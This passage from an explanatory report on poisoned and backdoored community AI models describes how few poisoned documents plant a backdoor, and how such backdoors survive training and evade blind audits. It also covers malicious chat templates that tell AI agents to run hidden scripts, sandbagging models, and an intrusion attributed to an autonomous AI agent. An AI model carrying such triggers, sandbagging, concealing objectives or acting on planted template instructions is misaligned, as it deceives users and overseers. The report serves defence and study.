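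Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to choose among at each point. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents weren't enough to plant the backdoor.

| Model size | Training text | Share of it in 250 poisoned documents |
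|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | about 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | about 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

Here the attacker's share of the training text fell by a factor of more than 20, and the result stayed about the same. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison because that percentage of their text is an enormous amount.

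The arithmetic of a training step suggests that adding more documents without the trigger dilutes the poison less than one might expect. Such documents probably overlap little with the triggered context, so training on them does little to weaken the triggered response.

Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a halfway point and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. They hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. This fits the sumac example, where three separate steps had a much larger effect than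 one step on three copies.

Fine-tuning gave a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service. They also cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make T5, an older Google model, treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

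Souly and colleagues chose a crude target behaviour, a model suddenly writing nonsense, partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without further fine-tuning. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that he was also worried about models engineered to refuse or give less help to certain groups, such as people who speak a particular language or show certain interests. He thought a merely impaired model is harder to notice than one that doesn't respond at all, which is fairly easy to spot.

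Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* quotes Anthropic as saying that the trend may not hold for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as planting flaws in code or bypassing safety measures. The Llama tests answer part of this, since that backdoor did bypass refusals, and Paxton-Fear's experiment involved flawed code. But both used fine-tuning, so neither shows that 250 documents in the pretraining text would produce such a behaviour in a finished chat model.

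*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* frames the open question as whether behaviours that are harder to train into a model need poisoned data that depart further from an ordinary dataset. Comparing the figures of ten and 250 doesn't settle this, because they come from very different set-ups.

### Are larger models easier to change?

Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones, according to both news reports. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on data that contained a small fraction of poison, and also concluded that larger models were significantly more susceptible. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, good or bad.

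In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) disagree that model size has a consistent effect. They ran representative published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the particular model and did not rise steadily with size. Some weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern ones. A backdoor that other researchers had reported to transfer almost perfectly between languages failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

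The language result is compatible with Bowen and colleagues' conclusion, because the earlier success was on larger models. The weaker results of weight editing have little bearing on how many examples a fine-tune needs. The two studies are consistent with a general tendency that has many exceptions, so anyone who wants to know how easily a given model changes would have to test that model.

### When narrow training has broad effects

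A behaviour can be narrow in when it appears and in what it consists of. Souly and colleagues tested when it appears. They fine-tuned Llama on poisoned data, then gave it harmful requests, some without the trigger and others with a phrase that only resembled the trigger. The model still refused at a high rate in both cases. On standard tests of ability, it did about as well as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned data.

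Their training data probably helped. For every harmful question with the trigger and an answer, they included one without the trigger and with a refusal. Such pairs penalise any change that spreads to requests without the trigger. Triggers are not always this precise. In Liu and colleagues' edited classifiers, symbols similar to the trigger also caused errors.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly on questions that have little to do with that task. This is called emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers intended. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since the same fine-tuned model can behave much worse on some questions than on others.

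A small calculation shows how such a spread can arise when someone fine-tunes a model to answer coding questions in one curt sentence, using only coding questions. Three numbers represent each prompt: one for what all prompts have in common, one for coding and one for cooking. A coding question is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a cooking question is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The adapter is the smallest possible, b(a·x), with b fixed as the direction that makes answers curt. Training must produce a row a such that a·x equals 1 on coding questions.

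If a starts at zero, gradient descent can only move it in the direction of the coding question, and it ends at (0.8, 0.6, 0). On the cooking question this row gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so recipes get 64% of the curtness. A row of about (0.49, 1.02, −0.65) would give 1 for coding and 0 for cooking. But it is 30% longer, so the weights would have to move further to reach it, and no training example pushes them there. In this toy case the general change is easier to learn than the narrow one because it is smaller and fits the training data equally well.

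Zhang and colleagues report results on real models that fit this picture but don't prove it. They compared the models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts and on the evaluation questions had moderate to high overlap, so fine-tuning had shifted how the models processed both in similar directions.

They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. How far the damage spreads therefore seems to depend partly on how the base model already groups its inputs, and we can't work out where the damage will appear from the fine-tuning examples alone.

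Zhang and colleagues tested whether the broad effect came from a poorly chosen learning schedule. They varied the schedule of one narrow fine-tune, but found no strong case in which the model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. This is evidence from a single task. They also left the data unchanged, and in the toy example, adding cooking questions with answers of normal length would make the narrow row the better fit.

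Training can change a model's behaviour broadly but only when a trigger is present. Sharma, who works on software supply-chain security, describes an experiment from the December 2025 paper *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley and colleagues. The training data consisted of 90 facts about subjects such as Wagner and cake. The model behaved like a normal assistant unless the trigger was present, in which case its answers to unrelated questions changed too. When a user asked about an overcrowded animal shelter, it recommended discreetly killing the weaker animals. Searching the training data for advice about animals would not have revealed the cause.

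Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken the safety training of chat models even when every example is benign. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to write better recipes might therefore unknowingly publish one that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Many fine-tuners train on text another model wrote, because this is cheaper than paying people to write. They can read the text and remove anything objectionable. In subliminal learning, however, a trait of the model that wrote the text (the teacher) passes to the model that trains on it (the student), even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* cites subliminal learning as evidence that a covert dataset, made up entirely of poisoned examples, can plant a specific sentiment in a model.

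This is less mysterious if the two models share a base. Let the teacher's weights be the base's weights plus a small change Δ, which makes it recommend aubergines. The student starts from the same base and learns to match the teacher's outputs on prompts about something else, such as continuing lists of numbers. For small changes, outputs move in proportion to the weights. Write J for the table that converts a change in weights into a change in outputs on these prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by JΔ, and one training step on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

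δ = η JᵀJΔ.

Multiplying δ by Δ shows how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ·δ = η |JΔ|².

Because a square can't be negative, the step moves the student partly in the teacher's direction whatever the prompts are about, unless the teacher and the base give identical outputs on them. If Δ was a gradient step towards recommending aubergines, this small step also makes the student recommend them more.

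Suppose a model has two weights and its aubergine score is their sum. Training the teacher raises each weight by 1, so its score rises by 2. The output on number lists depends only on the first weight. Training a student with the same base to match the teacher's numbers therefore raises only its first weight by 1, and its aubergine score rises by 1, half the teacher's increase. In a student with a different base, the first weight might have no effect on the aubergine score, or the opposite effect, and matching the numbers would then leave the score unchanged or lower it.

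The calculation assumes that the student can match the teacher's exact scores, but a public dataset usually contains only the text the teacher happened to produce, which carries much less information. The guarantee also covers only small steps, and real fine-tuning takes many steps. These limits make the transfer weaker and less certain, but they don't rule it out, and the covert dataset in the *Phantom Transfer* discussion did plant a sentiment. That dataset was poisoned throughout, so a student that gets most of its data elsewhere would presumably pick up less.

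When a model is fine-tuned on another model's outputs, reading or filtering the data is not enough to rule out a planted behaviour. If the data is a list of numbers, a filter for mentions of aubergines has nothing to remove. A downloader would also need to know which model generated the data and whether it had the same base as the student. The base-model tag on a hub shows only which model's weights the fine-tuner started from, and few uploaders name their training data.

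### Does a planted behaviour survive further training?

Downloaded models often go through more training, by the uploader, later fine-tuners or the downloader. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, made the persistence of backdoors a prominent concern by showing that they could survive safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. According to Souly and colleagues, the paper found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, so they did not test whether backdoors learned from the pretraining text also persist.

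Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study, led by a different Zhang, which suggests that gibberish backdoors from pretraining can survive two common kinds of later training. But the study's models had at most 7 billion weights, and the large ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

In their own test, they trained Pythia until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, though every version had worked almost perfectly at the start. One version declined faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps, so an early drop doesn't reliably predict how much of the backdoor will remain later.

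Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives the realistic training a company gives a base model before releasing it as an assistant. Semgrep's article therefore goes further than their experiments when it cites them as showing that a little poisoned pretraining data can produce persistent behaviour.

The overlap formula would predict slow decay. Clean text rarely resembles the triggered context, so each training step changes the triggered response only slightly. But triggered and ordinary prompts pass through the same tables, so some overlap remains, and the small changes can add up over thousands of steps. Yang and colleagues' one-row backdoor, which survived further fine-tuning nearly intact, is an extreme case of slow decay.

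Later training can more easily correct a behaviour that has no trigger. If a cooking model gives every user the wrong temperature for chicken, later training on correct poultry recipes targets the error directly, though training on cake recipes might leave it in place. A short fine-tune can easily take fewer than the 1,700 steps in the Pythia test, so the hobbyist's training may do little to a backdoor already in the base model.

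Defenders can try to remove a backdoor deliberately instead of relying on ordinary training to remove it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, Vaughan (2026) discusses 115 experiments by Huang and colleagues on whether defenders who don't know the trigger can do this in models that operate software tools. Vaughan calls the results encouraging but incomplete.

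## What has gone wrong on public hubs, and what do hubs check?

Researchers have planted behaviours in weights many times, but the attackers caught on public hubs so far have used simpler methods. They put harmful code in a script or model file, or rewrote the chat template, often under a name that people already trusted.

### Scripts and weight files that run code

In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. It imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released in April that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026).

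HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the security company identified the copy. The copy's model card repeated OpenAI's almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script from the repository. The script showed fake training output while it downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack worked only on Windows and failed without any visible error on other systems.

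The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unclear, since a download doesn't show that anyone ran the script. But the inflated numbers put the repository at the top of the list, so a high download count is poor evidence that other people have examined a model.

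HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script under another account. They had been online since 24 April, and their names looked like those of ordinary community derivatives. One was presented as a merge and another as an "uncensored" model, and most had "GGUF" in the name. Someone looking for a fine-tune to run at home could easily have come across them.

These attacks relied on the victim running a separate script, but an attacker doesn't need one if the weights file can itself run code. Pickle, an older format for saving data from Python programs, stores instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Opening a stranger's pickle file runs whatever instructions the stranger put in it.

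Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two such files. Each opened a connection that gave someone else control of the computer. Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face uses to check pickle files, hadn't flagged either one. Both had an unusual structure that the tool couldn't fully process. Screenshots suggested they had been on the hub for more than eight months. Karlo Zanki, who found them, thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a real campaign.

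There have been other cases since. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 language model that contained no weights, only malicious pickle code. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, whereas a model with even half a billion weights is about a gigabyte at 16 bits per weight. People still downloaded it 108 times in three days. The hub's scanners had either reported no problem or not yet finished. Rapid7, another security company, found attackers using pickle model files on Hugging Face to install remote-control software.

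### Chat templates and data added to model files

In November 2026, a researcher named Düzgün found five malicious repositories in a scan of about 3.27 million on Hugging Face. 黃 credits the scan to the security research group Malspark in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

Two of the repositories belonged to an account called Mir2k and offered "uncensored" language models as GGUF files. A program that loads a GGUF file reads the parts listed in the file's index and ignores anything after them. The attacker had added a Windows trojan after those parts, and the models still loaded and chatted normally. The trojan could record keystrokes, steal passwords and use the webcam.

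The attacker then changed the chat template so that the model began every answer with a command described as a technical fix. Users who pasted the command into a terminal extracted the trojan from the model file and ran it.

HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, suggests that loading the new template was enough to run the trojan. 黃's account, in which the user had to run the command, is more plausible. According to the security company JFrog, loading a GGUF file's template could run code in only one publicly known case. The flaw affected old versions of one program, and its developers have fixed it.

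The two accounts also differ on timing. HeadTopics reports that the first model went online on 14 November and the second two days later, both already containing the trojan, and that the attacker changed the templates on 26 November. 黃 writes that the early files were completely clean. Either way, the models were online for more than a week before they became dangerous, and a user who examined the template on 20 November would have found nothing wrong with it.

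The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, held models for programming. Their templates targeted AI agents, which are models that can run commands on the user's computer. When a conversation contained certain words, they added a hidden instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to act without asking could have run the script before the user noticed. Investigators couldn't determine what the script did.

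The timdedid models therefore had a trigger and a hidden behaviour, like a model with a backdoor in its weights, but both came from the template. Pillar Security had warned about malicious templates in GGUF files before these cases. It also found that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the download contained a different one, so users need to inspect the template in the file they downloaded.

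The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later. These figures don't measure how many computers were infected, because some people may have downloaded a Mir2k model before the template changed, and others presumably ignored the strange command.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this is not the rate of malicious models on the hub. Malspark's published tool, GGUF Radar, looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions in templates. If the main scan used similar checks, it would have passed a cooking model whose weights gave the wrong temperature for chicken.

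### Abandoned account names

Software usually fetches a model by its account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that this can deliver someone else's model even when both names are typed correctly.

Saraf and Balassiano found that after a Hugging Face user deleted their account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model under the old model's name. If this happened to the hobbyist with the cooking model, every app that fetched her model by name would get the new one.

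If she had first transferred the model to another account, the hub would have redirected requests from the old name to the new one. Apps would have kept working, so their developers would have had no reason to update the name. But if someone had then registered the old account name and recreated the model there, the redirect would have stopped and the apps would have received that person's model.

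The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. In both catalogues they found models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one abandoned account name from each catalogue and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote access, and both services ran the code. On Google's service, the researchers got into a container with limited access to the rest of the system. On Microsoft's, they gained the permissions of the customer's endpoint, the part of the service that runs the model. They removed the harmful code afterwards.

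They also found thousands of open-source projects, including several well-known ones, that referred to models with reclaimable names. Some of these names were in default settings, which users might never look at. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for abandoned models, and it now blocks customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. When Saraf and Balassiano published their work that September, they wrote that the wider risk still existed. They don't describe any criminal use of the method.

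Adapters seem exposed to the same problem, because an adapter's configuration file identifies its base model by name. If someone took over that name, the adapter's unchanged files would still pass an integrity check, but the user's software would apply them to a different model.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific version of a repository instead of the latest. Each version has an identifier calculated from its contents, so a stranger who recreates the repository can't produce the old identifier for different files. The download fails, and the developer learns that something has changed. Requesting a specific version would also have protected people who had chosen an early version of a Mir2k model from the later change to its template, though their file might still have contained the unused trojan. They also suggest keeping a private copy of an important model after checking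 it.

### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face is meant to scan every upload with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*. Such programs mostly compare files with known malware. The article describes attackers who stored malicious Android apps on the hub and kept replacing them with slightly different versions. Their repository had more than 6,000 recorded changes in about 29 days. The security company Bitdefender, which discovered the campaign, argued that Hugging Face didn't vet uploads well enough.

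Picklescan does a narrower check, searching the instructions in a pickle file for calls to dangerous functions without running them. Hugging Face also displays results from outside security companies' scanners. More scanners improve the chance of detecting a malicious file, but several missed the fake Qwen2 model. Scanning also doesn't protect people who download a model before the scan finishes.

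The safetensors format removes the need to recognise dangerous instructions, because it has no place for them. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each table of weights, along with its dimensions, its number type and the position of its data. The rest of the file is the data. For a 2 by 2 table of 16-bit numbers, the header might give the position as bytes 0 to 8. The loading program copies those eight bytes into memory and treats them as four numbers, and it never runs them as instructions, whatever they contain.

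The header must also account for all the data in the file. Analysts at Spectrum Security point out in 黃's article that this prevents anyone from appending a trojan to a safetensors file, as Mir2k did with GGUF. They warn that an attack through an altered chat template would still work, because the template is in a separate file. The format also doesn't restrict the values of the weights, so the four numbers in the example could come from legitimate training or from an edit that plants a backdoor.

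Hugging Face also marks some organisations as verified, which helps users tell a company's real account from an imitation. The mark shows who controls the account and has little to do with the quality of its models. Most hobbyists who publish fine-tunes are unverified, so the lack of a mark is not a sign of malice.

The table shows how well these measures would have worked in the cases above. It also includes a hypothetical backdoored fine-tune and PoisonGPT, the edited model that Mithril Security uploaded under a misspelt account name.

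| Case | Malware and pickle scans | Safetensors | Looking closely at the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | Didn't stop it in time | No help, because the harm was in a script | Would have exposed the imitation |
| Malicious pickle files | Missed at least three | Would have prevented the attack | Would have exposed the fake Qwen2 model |
| November 2026 repositories | Didn't stop them in time | Would have blocked the added trojan but not the templates | Would have shown new, unknown uploaders |
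| Takeover of an abandoned name | Might catch malware but not a substituted model | Would block code in the weights file but not a substituted model | Little help, because the name is right |
| PoisonGPT | No help | No help | Would have exposed the imitation |
| Backdoored fine-tune under its maker's own name | No help | No help | No help |

Even perfect code scanners would not change the last row, because none of these measures determines a model's behaviour from its weights. A later section covers scanners that researchers have built to look for backdoors in weights.

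When someone reports a malicious repository, Hugging Face can remove it. This limits the damage but doesn't protect people who have already downloaded the files, and attackers can open new accounts. In late November 2026, JFrog found fake video game cheats advertised on 3,501 Spaces, the Hugging Face pages that normally host model demonstrations. The Spaces belonged to 175 accounts and led visitors to password-stealing software, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The attackers had also created at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces, but JFrog believes that the attackers expected their pages to last only a couple of days and had prepared replacements.

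The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. It isn't clear whether the purchase has changed any of Hugging Face's checks. In both November cases, outside researchers found the malicious material, and Hugging Face took it down after they reported it.

### The July 2026 intrusion

All these attackers uploaded their own files or took over a name. An intruder with enough control of the hub's systems could replace a file in a genuine account, and users would see no misspelt name or unfamiliar uploader. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems.

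Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and run code on one of Hugging Face's machines. The intruder then stole credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal groups of computers. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

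Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company made a stronger claim about its published software packages and the container images it uses to run software, saying it had verified that they were clean. "No evidence" could mean that staff checked every model file, or that the records they examined showed no sign of a change. The company released the statement within days of the intrusion's discovery, while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data.

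The intruder is not known to have altered any stored model, and there is no particular reason to suspect that they did. Someone who saved a model's hash before July could check that model by comparing the saved hash with the hash of the current file. A hash taken from the hub today would be weaker evidence, because an intruder who could replace the file might also have been able to replace the hash. A publisher's signature could help if the signing key was stored outside the hub.

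Hugging Face said it had closed the two routes into its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing the stolen credentials. It also tightened its internal controls and monitoring. These measures help protect the hub from intruders, but they don't include checks on the weights that users upload.

### Has anyone found a backdoor in the weights of a public fine-tune?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a community fine-tune, except those that researchers planted. PoisonGPT, which was on a public hub, was a demonstration made by Mithril. In the criminal cases above, the reported harm came from scripts, pickle code, templates or added programs. Semgrep's statement about widely used open models is consistent with this.

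The absence of known cases is more reassuring if such backdoors are likely to be found. Suppose the hub had 20 backdoored models, each with an independent 50% chance of public exposure. The chance that all 20 would remain unknown is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so the absence of known cases would be strong evidence against there being that many. If each had only a 1% chance of exposure, that chance would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the absence would be very weak evidence.

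Some kinds of tampering would probably be exposed. If a popular model recommended the same brand of olive oil to everyone, users would be likely to notice and complain. Exposure is much less likely if a model misbehaves only after a rare phrase, particularly if the model has few users. Unlike a trojan, such a backdoor leaves no suspicious program for an antivirus scanner to find. Even someone who noticed the behaviour would have trouble showing that it was deliberate, because careless training can also produce strange answers.

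Criminals have probably had little use for backdoors in weights. Most of the attackers on the hub wanted passwords, money or control of a computer, which ordinary malware gets them directly. With a backdoor in the weights, they would have to wait until someone used the model where its output could do harm and the trigger appeared.

AI agents make the wait more worthwhile for attackers, because an agent can output commands that the computer carries out. The timdedid templates suggest that attackers have already noticed this. Templates are easier to change than weights, so attackers may have little reason to switch to editing weights unless users and hubs start checking templates routinely. The cost of editing weights would not be much of an obstacle, at least for simple behaviours, judging by Liu and colleagues' automated sessions.

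## Why can testing miss a narrow change, and can one be undetectable?

Most testers give a model prompts and read its answers, so they can easily miss behaviour that depends on a rare condition. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape every feasible test, though the networks in their proofs are quite unlike ordinary fine-tuned models.

### How many prompts does it take?

Suppose a share p of the prompts a tester might use would reveal the behaviour. One random prompt misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability

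(1 − p)ⁿ.

For small p this is close to e raised to the power −pn. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once needs this to fall to 0.05, which happens when pn is about 3. The number of prompts is therefore

n ≈ 3/p.

If one prompt in 100 reveals the behaviour, about 300 prompts are usually enough to find it, but if only one in a million does, it takes about three million. A person who spent ten seconds on each answer would need nearly a year without a break to read them all.

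The formula also gives an upper limit on p when a test finds no bad answers. After 1,000 prompts with no bad answers, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%. If the model then gets 50,000 similar requests a day, it could still give up to 150 bad answers a day.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will get in use and that the tester recognises every bad answer. If the tester writes only in English and the trigger is a Welsh phrase, p is zero and no number of English prompts will reveal the change. If the model gives a bad answer to 70% of the prompts that meet the condition, and the tester notices half of those answers, the number of prompts needed roughly triples.

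An attacker who knows the trigger doesn't have to find it by chance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval program. The bank can check the program's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but it will probably miss errors on rare ones. A dishonest supplier could then sell customers a small alteration to their application that guarantees approval.

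A tester who knows roughly where to look also has a much better chance of finding the change. Suppose one in 500 questions to a cooking model is about the safe temperature for chicken, and the model always gets it wrong. Someone asking random questions would need about 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of exposing the error, while a tester who thinks to ask about chicken temperatures would need only one question.

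### Searching for an exact trigger

Instead of sampling prompts at random, a tester could try every possible trigger. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a single-token trigger is easy to find if the tester can recognise its effect. Two tokens in a particular order give about 16 billion combinations, and three give

128,256³ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵.

At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 67,000 years. The tester could save time by packing many candidates into one long prompt, since 10,000 tokens of text contain nearly 10,000 runs of three tokens. That would cut the number of prompts to about 210 billion, but each would take far more compute to process, and the method fails if the trigger works only at the start of a message.

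This calculation applies to triggers that need exact wording. Many triggers also respond to similar wording, which a later section covers, and testers are more likely to come across a trigger by chance if it is a whole topic.

### Why average scores hide narrow changes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a score, usually the percentage of right answers. Suppose a base model gets 800 of the 1,000 questions on a cooking benchmark right, and an edit spoils two of those answers, both about chicken. The score falls from 80% to 79.8%, which doesn't show that the lost answers share a topic. With a fresh random set of 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move the score by two points.

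New errors and new correct answers can also cancel out in the score. If a fine-tuned model misses 40 questions the base model got right and correctly answers 40 the base model got wrong, the score is still exactly 80%, although 80 answers have changed. Comparing the models question by question would expose the changes. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes answers in both directions, so a tester would still have to read the changed answers to see whether anything was wrong with them.

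Both problems apply to the small benchmark changes in the PoisonGPT demonstration and the automated edits of November 2026. An unchanged score rules out broad damage to what the benchmark measures, but it is very weak evidence about a behaviour that no question tests.

### Teams and agents that knew something was hidden

In a blind auditing experiment, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. The auditors have an advantage over ordinary users because they have time, tools and reason to suspect the model.

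Marks and colleagues ran an early version in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Asking the model did not work under realistic conditions, but the teams could also use tools that break a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret.

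Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the experiment thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, varying both the training that planted it and the training that stopped the model from confessing. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

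| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three ways to change the format, such as writing the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with another model supplying many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Results from an automated auditing tool called Petri | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

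Access to the model's internals helped only with some models. On the easiest group, the five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two groups with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four points. One reason is that the agent used its tools badly. It followed false leads from noisy results, and it never made the model continue plain text in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

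Behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery, were easy to find through chat. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered a narrower behaviour, which was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When varied inputs from another model made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to find the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

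The experiment could not measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. A stronger agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a behaviour with a tighter condition. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only for users who already held extreme views of that kind. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and in at most 1% when the politician was someone else.

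On ordinary chats, the fine-tunes were almost the same as their base models. Lamerton and Roger measured the average difference between each fine-tune's next-token probabilities and its base model's, where zero means identical, and got less than 0.006 for each fine-tune. This average can also hide a narrow change, because a value of 0.005 could come from a tiny difference at every token, or from a difference of 5 at one token in a thousand and none anywhere else.

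The auditors in this study could only query the models, and Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it with any of five questioning techniques. Telling them what condition triggered the loyalty made no difference. When they knew which politician to ask about, the success rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique.

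Each of these rates comes from only 30 answers, so by the 3/n rule, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. But the result was zero for every model and technique at the three lowest levels of knowledge, which makes it more convincing.

A tester could try every plausible politician with every plausible condition. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per pair, that takes 200,000 conversations. The tester would also need to run the same conversations on an untrained model, because in one test run with full knowledge of the loyalty, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations.

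In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the human auditors' main problem was false alarms. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless a password was present. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by talking to the models and examining their internal activity. It correctly identified one sandbagger but missed the other and accused all three harmless models.

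The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score as calling every model a sandbagger. The first team had deliberately chosen confusing models, and ordinary questioning mostly worked in an easier practice round. A single game also can't give a reliable error rate, but this one does show that a strange answer is poor evidence of a hidden behaviour.

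Auditors can do better when they have the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying 100 random training conversations looked. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, Haiku gave seven the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. Those five are fewer than half of the dozen or so poisoned conversations expected in the sample, but they would have been enough to start an investigation.

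Auditors can miss many harmful fine-tunes even when they have the training data and the original model. The auditing agents in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) had both, along with the fine-tuned model, and caught about 50% of harmful fine-tunes while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. If one fine-tune in 1,000 were harmful, a hub that checked 100,000 would catch about 50 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 999 harmless ones. Most hubs couldn't run this check, because few uploaders publish their training data.

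### What "undetectable" means in theory

These results depend on the auditors' skill, and a better method might find what they missed. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether someone could plant a backdoor that no future method would find.

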